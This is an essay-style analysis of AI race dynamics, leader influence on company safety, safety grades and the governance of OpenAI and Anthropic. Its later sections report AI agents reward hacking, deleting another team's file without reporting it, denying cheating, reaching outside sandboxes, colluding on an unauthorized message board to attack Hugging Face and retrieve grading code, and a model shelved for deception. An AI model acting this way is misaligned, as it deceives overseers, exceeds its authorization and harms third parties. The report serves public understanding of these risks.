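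Trust matters as well as information. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and asks what it would take for two such companies to stop.

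In this earlier model, stopping is permanent, and each company suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes, even if both would have preferred to stop. If trust is high, they almost certainly stop. At intermediate levels, either can happen, and better monitoring can at first make things worse, because a company that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped has less reason to stop first. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough.

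A leader's reputation therefore matters even if the leader never gets a chance to act on it. If Altman believes Musk would never stop, or Musk believes the same of Altman, that belief alone can keep both companies racing.

### People and language models in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had about 340 people play a race game in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player in front won a large prize but risked losing everything. That risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90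 percent. For example, someone who chose unsafe development half the time in a 60 percent game had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

The researchers had predicted that players would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but players did not. A player's general appetite for risk also didn't predict unsafe choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns. When two players were level and one had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the safe player would play unsafe next. Players who were behind also took more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title implies. The effect was barely statistically significant when the analysis accounted for each player's opening move, and not significant when it didn't. Somebody should test these patterns again, since the researchers looked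 for them only after their predictions had failed.

People also played very differently under identical rules. Some rarely made unsafe moves, others nearly always did, and those who started with an unsafe move tended to keep making them. This is modest evidence against the idea that incentives alone determine what a decision-maker will do. But the players had no investors, and losers kept all their earlier winnings, whereas losing an AI race would not protect anyone from a catastrophe.

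In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people had played unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. Each model played much more uniformly than the people did.

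The results don't show that Google's models are reckless, because a model's moves, safe or unsafe, are weak evidence of its values if it has lost track of the score. In a separate check, a small model from Alibaba recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time. Giving it the correct arithmetic raised its rate of unsafe play from 52 to 61 percent. Pham and colleagues ran this check on only that model, and the others may have understood the game better.

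### Would one project be safer?

In most of these models, having fewer developers leads to better outcomes. In Gan's main version, the chance of catastrophe is 81 percent with four racing companies, 75 percent with three and 53 percent with two. A single company would have a hurdle of just r, so it would move as slowly as companies would under the best common rule. One could read this as a case for merging the Western companies into one project.

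Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that merging the West's projects is probably a bad idea, while stressing how uncertain the answer is. A merger would end the race between Western companies, but regulation could slow that race too, and competition sometimes encourages safety. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling all the West's chips might widen the American lead and so allow more time to pause. But China might merge its own projects in response, and politicians who had created a national project to beat China would find it hard to let it slow down. RAND, using a model of the race between countries, also expects incentives to keep favoring faster development.

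It is also unclear whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it would also be the most valuable target in the world.

Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. Nobody else in the West would have comparable AI, so the project could keep its best systems for itself without losing customers. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to discover that someone had trained a secret loyalty into a model. The project could have a constitution with checks and balances, but its leaders might abandon them once they were powerful enough, whereas competitors would be harder to get rid of.

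The race models don't cover this objection because their outcomes don't include a seizure of power. In Gan's model, a single developer is safe because it has no rivals to beat and wants to protect its future profits. If its leaders wanted to rule the country, the lack of rivals would make it dangerous.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, make a related argument about the AI systems themselves. If each superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a world with only one has a 90 percent chance of getting one that doesn't, while a world with many would probably have some that do. This assumes that whether one system shares human values is independent of whether the others do. Companies that copy each other's training methods could easily produce many systems with the same fault. People also might not survive a war between superintelligences, even with a few of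 them as allies.

A merger therefore lowers the risk of an accident but raises the risk of tyranny. A common limit on speed avoids most of that tradeoff because it slows the race and leaves several companies in existence, but someone has to enforce it.

### Leaders who care about more than profit

The companies in these models care about a catastrophe mostly because it would end their own prospects, though real leaders may also care about everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge in a footnote that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies considered harm to society.

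Gan's formula gives a rough idea of how much the leaders would have to care about preventing a catastrophe to slow down enough without a common rule. If all three cared 33 times as much about that as about their company's stake, and gave no extra weight to getting AI's benefits sooner, the racing hurdle would fall from 8.3 percent to 0.25 percent. They would then slow down as much as under the best common rule. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, and who gives those lives much weight, should care far more than 33 times as much about preventing it as about a company.

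But all three leaders would have to feel this way. If one did and the other two cared only about profit, that leader could do little better than the 57 percent that Gan calculates for a company acting alone.

Company leaders would also have to agree about the danger. In the models, every company has the same estimate of the risk, but real leaders disagree about it. A chief executive who thinks the risk is tiny will race however much he cares about humanity, and his rivals will have less reason to hold back.

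Concern for humanity can even make a race worse, because leaders who care about safety but trust only themselves to provide it will cut corners to win. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team's high enmity may come from greed or from an honest belief that a rival's success would be terrible for the world. OpenAI's founders believed this about DeepMind, and Sutskever and Brockman came to fear much the same of Musk.

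## Whether the person in charge changes how safe a company's AI is

Nobody has measured how much a chief executive affects the safety of a company's AI. Economists have measured how much leaders matter to countries and ordinary companies, but they had trouble separating a leader's effect from other causes. A country's economy may improve after an election because the new president is better, or because a recession was ending anyway. Similarly, an AI company may be careful because of its leader, or its founders and staff may have already been careful and picked a leader who agreed with them.

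### Leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying national leaders who died in office. The timing of a fatal heart attack or plane crash has nothing to do with the economy, so if growth then changes by more than it usually does, the change of leader is probably the reason. Among 1,108 leaders who governed between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 such deaths with enough data. They excluded assassinations because trouble in a country can provoke them.

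For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after. Growth jumps around anyway, so they had to work out how large a change to expect by chance. If a country's yearly growth has variance σ², the difference between two five-year averages has variance 2σ²/5. They therefore calculated:

J = the average of (change in growth)² / (2σ²/5)

If leaders make no difference, J should be about 1. If they do make a difference:

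J = 1 + 5θ²(1 − ρ)/σ²

Here θ is how much a leader one standard deviation better than average adds to yearly growth, and ρ is the correlation between successive leaders' quality. J was 1.312. If σ is a typical 6 percentage points and successive leaders' quality is uncorrelated, θ is about 1.5 percentage points a year. A country that grew that much faster for 20 years would end up roughly a third richer than it otherwise would have.

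In China, the best-known case, growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent after his death. But across all 57 deaths, growth was about as likely to get worse as to get better, because some leaders were better than their successors. Jones and Olken also repeated the test using dates five or six years before the deaths and found no unusual change in growth.

The effect came from autocrats, for whom θ was 2.1 points, and especially from those who ruled without political parties or a legislature. Jones and Olken found no effect in democracies, but they had only about 22 deaths of democratic leaders to study, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

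If companies work like countries, leaders should matter most where nobody can stop them, such as at Musk's xAI and Zuckerberg's Meta. These companies could be much safer or much more dangerous than average.

J can stay near 1 even when leaders matter a great deal, because ρ is near 1 if each leader closely resembles the last. An AI company that replaced its chief executive with a loyal deputy might carry on exactly as before, and people would wrongly conclude that the old one hadn't mattered.

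Nobody can repeat Jones and Olken's study of leaders' deaths on AI companies, because no head of a frontier company has died in office. Sam Altman's removal in 2023 is not a substitute, because it wasn't random and didn't last long enough. Safety is also harder to measure than growth. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but they might have missed a real change because wars are so rare, and AI catastrophes are even rarer.

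### Managers who change companies

In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed top managers from one company to another. Suppose one company usually borrows 20 percent of its value and another borrows 40 percent. A new finance chief raises borrowing to 30 percent at the first, then moves to the second and raises it to 50 percent. The comparison separates the effect of her style, 10 points at each company, from the 20-point difference between the companies. Using such comparisons, Bertrand and Schoar found that managers' personal styles explained a significant part of the differences in how companies invested, borrowed and organized themselves.

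Whether to hold back a model or give the safety team more computers is a company policy, much like whether to borrow. But a manager's policies can reflect what the board already wanted. A board that has decided to cut costs hires a known cost-cutter, and the cuts then look like the manager's style. Anthropic's founders and early staff similarly wanted the company to take the risk of catastrophe seriously, so Amodei's caution may be a reason he has the job as well as a cause of what the company does.

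The method also needs people who have run more than one company, and nobody has run two frontier AI companies. Musk was co-chair of OpenAI before he founded xAI, and Amodei was a senior researcher at OpenAI before he founded Anthropic, but neither was in sole charge there. AI has also changed so much since they left that a difference between their old and new companies would be hard to attribute to them.

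### How much is luck

Some management scholars object that much of the measured effect of chief executives is chance. Suppose chief executives make no difference, a company's yearly results are pure luck, and each person serves for five years. Some people will still have better averages than others because they had luckier years. With many chief executives, differences between those averages will account for about a fifth of the variation in yearly results, so a researcher who credited each leader with everything that happened during their term would find a 20 percent effect where there was none. If everyone served for two years, the false effect would be 50 percent.

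Jones and Olken allow for this by testing whether growth changed more than chance would explain. Other researchers study decisions instead of profits, because managers control decisions more directly.

Luck is an even bigger problem when people compare disasters. A leader who runs a 10 percent risk of a disaster every year has a 59 percent chance of getting through five years without one, and will then probably look responsible. A leader who runs half that risk has a 23 percent chance of at least one disaster in the same period. Comparing what AI companies do and how their models behave in tests is therefore better than counting their disasters.

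### Grades for the companies

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators for its summer 2026 index. Scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The table also gives the scores from a year earlier, taken from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Grade in 2026 | Grade for existential safety in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
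| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | | 0.33 | F | F |

Companies whose leaders face few checks score badly on the index. Musk's xAI and Liang's DeepSeek fail, and Zuckerberg's Meta gets a D+. But part of the score depends on a company's structure and governance, so a company loses points simply because nobody can overrule its leader. Jones and Olken's result also suggests that some such companies should score very well, but none do.

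The three companies with the best scores are also rich, American and experienced. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told an interviewer he didn't know which of these explained their scores. xAI is rich and American too, which leaves experience or the person in charge as possible reasons for its F.

xAI's score fell by almost half in a year, with Musk in charge throughout. The institute has changed some of the indicators since 2025, but the other six companies with scores in both years all improved. Musk's opinion of AI risk can hardly explain the fall, since he has warned about the danger for more than a decade. The experts concluded that leaders' reassuring public statements at xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't match what their companies did.

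They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Because the four companies' leaders have different characters, competition is a likelier explanation than the leaders themselves. According to Krishan, Google DeepMind and Meta went further by dropping their promises entirely, while Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs depend partly on what competitors do.

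The index grades companies, and as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, it doesn't certify how safely any particular model behaves. Even the best companies get only a D+ for existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping very advanced AI under control. Amodei thinks the danger depends largely on what the people building and governing AI choose to do. But if Mowshowitz is right that even Anthropic's practices fall far short, a good leader can raise a company from an F to a C+ without making it safe.

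### How often the models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a more direct comparison of the models themselves. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets a good result by cheating. The test has 25 scenarios built from ordinary tasks, and Gray Swan repeats each version five times. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that a person asked to free up shared storage. The agent deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

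Gray Swan gives the rates for OpenAI's models and Gemini 4, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports the others.

| Model | Company | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
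| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models are almost at opposite ends of this table, though they all come from the laboratory Hassabis runs. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash are 55 points apart, a larger gap than the one between the best OpenAI model and Grok. So models from one company under one leader can differ more than models from companies with very different leaders.

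Hassabis may still have had some influence. Gemini 3.8 Flash is from an older generation and Google's cheaper line of models, so he may have seen the problem and had his staff fix it in Gemini 4, or Google may take less care with its cheaper models. Either way, who runs the company is a poor predictor of how a particular model will behave.

The order at the top of the table is less certain than it looks. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4 percent, so a single scenario could have put Claude Fable 5.2 behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

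In July, by contrast, OpenAI's models tried to cheat more often than Anthropic's when Britain's AI Security Institute tested five of them on hacking tasks. The Chinese technology site 智东西 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 percent. The rate was 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the five also did not admit to cheating when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

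The two tests are too different to show exactly how much either company improved. But if OpenAI did overtake Anthropic between July and December, it did so without changing its chief executive, though its July result was very poor.

### The attack on Hugging Face

That month, OpenAI was testing how good its AI agents were at hacking. The agents were supposed to work separately inside sealed-off computers, but METR's August investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had been communicating on an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face and broke into its systems.

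METR thought that most of the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI would score the test, although early reports assumed they were looking for the answers. According to an OpenAI statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), five agents also built on the others' work on July 19 to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change the test's settings and retrieve private grading code.

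OpenAI's response to the attack suggests that both bad luck and bad management played a part. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and concluded that isolating such models was not enough to contain them. OpenAI now monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools, so it presumably hadn't monitored all of them before. The experts behind the safety index, who stopped collecting evidence in early June, had already advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before doing so widely, rather than afterwards. OpenAI's managers could therefore have known about this weakness before the attack.

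Amodei has remarked that milder incidents happened across the industry, and there is good evidence that he is right. All five models that AISI tested in July tried to cheat, and some attacked systems outside the task. In one case, AISI had mistakenly made the task impossible to complete. The model kept trying, wrote code to reach internet services outside AISI's systems, and set off a security alarm, though it did no damage. Claude has also hacked outsiders, in the incidents that Anthropic at first blamed on a misconfiguration.

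If every company has such incidents, the training methods they share are probably the main cause, and the worst incident could have happened to any of them. Amodei's remark helps his case for rules that apply to everyone, but he was also admitting to faults at his own company, which makes it more believable.

Even so, managers' decisions can determine whether the same cause leads to a mild incident or a severe one. Somebody at OpenAI decided how many agents to run at once, how closely to watch them and how well to separate them from the internet. Nobody outside the company knows whether Altman made any of those decisions or even heard about them. To judge whether OpenAI was reckless or unlucky, people would need to know how many agents each company runs and how often those agents break out, and no company publishes both.

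The companies' behavior after an incident is easier to compare. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited two signs of growing risk, the attack and Astra's hacking ability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an article summarizing a later post by Altman and Brockman, reports that OpenAI said its pause hurt its competitive position. On this occasion, Altman's company was at least as frank as Amodei's was about its own hacking incidents.

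### The model OpenAI shelved

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model was too deceptive for OpenAI's standards and went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two tests, which measured whether it kept to the tasks people had authorized and whether it reported truthfully what it had done.

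Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a real sacrifice for OpenAI. The company was releasing new models within weeks of each other and had expected Astra to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. That ability is one of the things business customers pay most for. According to the Future of Life Institute, the computer scientist Stuart Russell had complained in the summer index that companies were planning to release new systems even when this was demonstrably unsafe, but OpenAI did not do so in this case.

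OpenAI also gave up fairly little. It could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, and its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by November 17. The decision therefore left OpenAI without a better model to sell for at most about seven weeks.

Many other chief executives would probably have shelved the model too, and even one who cared only about profit might have. A second public failure two months after the attack on Hugging Face would have badly damaged OpenAI. Customers also don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then lies about it, especially if it works for days unsupervised.

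On the other hand, Google and xAI did release models that cheat in more than half of Gray Swan's runs. Their leaders may not have known this, since Gray Swan published its results later and neither company has said what its own tests found. Nobody has published GPT-6.1 Astra's score on the same test, so we can't tell whether OpenAI held back a model that its competitors would have released. If it did, that would be fairly strong evidence that OpenAI has higher standards, though not that Altman is the reason for them.

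Altman's part in the decision is unclear. Jain gave the reasons in public, and her team may have made the decision. But the institute's experts note that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. If they can also override Jain's team, Altman could have released the model anyway, and he deserves some credit for not doing so.

### Anthropic's six weeks

In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that he wanted time to make the model better aligned and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that six weeks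 was "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project used a computer model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. To judge a proposal, the group runs the model with and without it under many different assumptions, then reports the median difference in when AI reaches certain abilities. Lifland adds that the group thinks its figure for Anthropic's delay is slightly too low.

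A six-week pause in training can set Anthropic back by less than three days because only the training run stops. Its researchers keep looking for better methods, its existing models keep helping them, and new chips keep arriving. A run that starts in January can use everything they learn in the meantime, so it should produce a better model than one that started in November. Anthropic mainly loses the help the new model would have provided during those six weeks.

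An invented example shows the size of that loss. Suppose the new model would make Anthropic's research 6 percent faster than the old one does. By going without it for 42 days, Anthropic would lose 6 percent of 42 days of research, or about two and a half days. This calculation is much simpler than the group's own, but it gives a similar result.

A shorter delay has a larger effect if Anthropic repeats it. The company has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop the next, which means its researchers work without their best model during each wait. Lifland estimates that if the waits continued throughout the period of rapid progress, AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about four weeks later.

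Amodei and the AI Futures Project can both be right, because they are measuring different things. Since the typical top model leads for only seven weeks, a six-week delay could end Anthropic's lead while hardly changing when somebody builds a dangerous system. But the group's estimate leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. If better security stops a spy from stealing the next model, those six weeks will have been worth far more than three days.

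A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the delay is real, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and been about to use its computing power for later stages of training anyway. Another replies that Amodei announced the delay so publicly that somebody at the company would probably expose him if it were a sham. METR's staff inside Anthropic should also be able to check.

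Amodei's decision to order the delay is better evidence that the choice of chief executive matters than Altman's earlier pause in training at OpenAI. Altman's pause lasted longer than many people would have predicted, but it came only after his company's agents had attacked somebody, whereas Amodei acted before anything similar had forced him to. He also announced the delay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when a hired manager might have been especially anxious to please new shareholders.

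But his circumstances made the decision easier. Anthropic had just raised a lot of money and was level with OpenAI. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thinks the leading American companies have also become less worried about China catching up, and that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn. If so, almost anyone in Amodei's position could have given up six weeks.

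Dearnaley also explains why someone as worried as Amodei might not stop for longer. Suppose Amodei thinks building superintelligence quickly has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic does it and a 60 percent chance if a competitor does. He will then delay only as long as he can without losing the race. A chief executive with the same values but a better opinion of Altman might see no harm in stopping for a year. A leader's opinion of his rivals can therefore matter as much as his concern for safety.

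### What would settle it

The cleanest evidence would come from a sudden change of leader. If Musk or Zuckerberg left unexpectedly and somebody very different took over, researchers could compare the company's cheating rates, release delays and safety spending before and after. One case would prove little, but it would be most informative at the companies whose heads have the most power. Researchers would need to start collecting these figures now, while the current leaders are still there.

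Records of particular decisions could be available sooner. They could show whether Altman's safety staff deserve the credit for talking him out of releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, or whether he does for choosing to wait when the staff disagreed with each other. The outside evaluators who now work inside OpenAI and Anthropic may learn how such decisions were made, though they may not be free to publish what they learn. A court could also force OpenAI to disclose its records, as happened in Musk's lawsuit. California is now suing the company over the attack on Hugging Face, as the Los Angeles Times (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI*.

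Comparing how different leaders respond to the same bad news would also help. In the first week of December, Gray Swan reported that Google and xAI each had a model that cheats more than half the time. Hassabis has an easier problem, because his laboratory has already built a model that seldom cheats. Still, both leaders and their customers now know about the fault. If one leader withdraws or retrains his model within a few weeks and the other keeps selling his, it will be harder to argue that competition determined their decisions.

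## Who can overrule the head of an AI company

A chief executive's character matters less if somebody else can stop a bad decision. Depending on the company, that could be a nonprofit board, a trust, a parent company, outside evaluators, a court or a government. A fair test of each check is whether it has ever made a company do something its head didn't want.

### OpenAI fires Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. He had his job back within five days.

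On paper, OpenAI's board had unusual power over the company. It governed the nonprofit that controlled the business building OpenAI's models, and its directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. The directors chose their own successors, so no shareholder could replace them.

OpenAI's board had six directors that November. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman as chairman, and Brockman resigned the same day.

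The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications", which made it hard for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples, but Toner offered some in a podcast interview six months later. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. In 2025, Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, accusing Altman of lying and of setting his executives against each other.

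People still disagree about whether OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman over safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded that a breakdown in trust had led to his removal, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that his conduct hadn't required it. The new board had an obvious interest in that finding, but the old board hadn't mentioned safety in its announcement either. The distinction may not matter much, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't trust what they're told about safety procedures.

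The directors had told hardly anyone in advance, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, found out only minutes before the public. On Sunday night he offered Altman and Brockman a new AI laboratory at Microsoft. OpenAI's employees had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the sale was now in doubt. Nearly all of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. The signers included Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive on Friday, and Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the firing.

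Sutskever testified that the directors also talked to Anthropic that weekend about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Toner disputes parts of his account. The merger never happened, but it would have been the closest any company has come to keeping the promise in OpenAI's charter.

Late on Tuesday the board gave in, and Altman returned. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

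Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks OpenAI's directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. He points out in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that Altman is still at the company, while the directors who cared most about safety and many of the researchers who agreed with them have gone. He and Idan Reiter compare those directors to the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, whom Unilever accepted when it bought the ice cream company in 2000. In 2021 the Ben & Jerry's directors refused to renew the license of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever responded by giving the partner permanent rights to the brand there, and later got rid of its entire ice cream business.

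The OpenAI directors also made mistakes that another board could avoid. They had no successor the staff would accept and didn't explain their decision to the people whose support they needed. A board that published its evidence on the first day might have kept enough of the staff to survive. Still, a board that can fire the chief executive but can't keep the company running afterwards has much less power than its legal documents suggest.

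### What OpenAI's nonprofit still controls

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end its nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both officials must ensure that charities use their assets for charitable purposes, and OpenAI needed them not to object. This is one of the few clear cases of outsiders changing a major decision by Altman's company.

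In October 2025, OpenAI finished restructuring its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares and appoints every director of the business. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions on safety, including the release of a model.

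Fried doubts that this constrains the directors any more than the old arrangement did. Gioino reports that nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, so they mostly oversee themselves. The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Gioino adds that Altman selected the current board.

The committee has not publicly overruled Altman. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Saachi Jain, an OpenAI employee, gave the explanation. A veto can still influence managers without being used, because they may drop plans they expect the committee to reject. Outsiders cannot tell how often that happens.

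The attorneys general could also agree to loosen the arrangement. Fried wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask for this if its structure makes its shares hard to sell. He is less worried than some critics about OpenAI dropping "safely" from its mission statement, because the Foundation must still answer to the attorneys general on safety.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk sued to reverse OpenAI's change into a business. He accused the company, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and accused Microsoft of helping them. The trial in Oakland, California, included three weeks of testimony, some from former directors who said Altman had misled them.

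On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors decided unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. Fortune (2026) notes that the jury didn't rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jury also didn't reach the claim against Microsoft or OpenAI's defense that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival company. The verdict was only advisory, but DW reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

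The lawsuit didn't change how OpenAI is run, but it produced much of what the public knows about the company's leaders, including the founders' emails and Sutskever's account of the firing. Executives who expect a court to read their messages may be a little more careful, or they may put less in writing.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five people with no financial interest in the company, choose most of its board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trustees would first choose one of five directors, then two and finally three. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic wants them to be independent enough to balance the public's interests against those of its stockholders.

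Anthropic's trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they act mainly through the directors they pick (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The company must also notify them before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

The trust has been slow to use its main power, which is to appoint directors. It was due to have its full powers by November 2024, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was empty in early October 2026. Jay Kreps had left that seat in May, a month after the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The trust's directors therefore seem to have held a majority for only a few weeks that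 spring.

The empty seat left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The shareholders had chosen Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and the investor Yasmin Razavi. In a tie, the chief executive has the deciding vote unless he has a conflict of interest. Amodei, as chief executive, could therefore have won a vote even if every director chosen by the trust had opposed him.

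When Anthropic filed to sell shares, the trust had four members, none of them AI researchers. Neil "Buddy" Shah runs a health charity, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

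### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 but gave the buyers almost no say. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
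| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on a few matters | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

The founders keep 50.1 percent of the vote even if Anthropic issues more shares or they give away their own, as each has promised to do with 80 percent of them. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that any four of the seven founders can decide this vote, so Amodei needs three allies, one of whom could be his sister. If no majority of the founders agrees, their votes follow those of the public. The special share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

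Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the founders' share doesn't count in electing the trust's directors. The founders normally choose only the remaining directors, who are a minority of the board. But Mowshowitz reads the same filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

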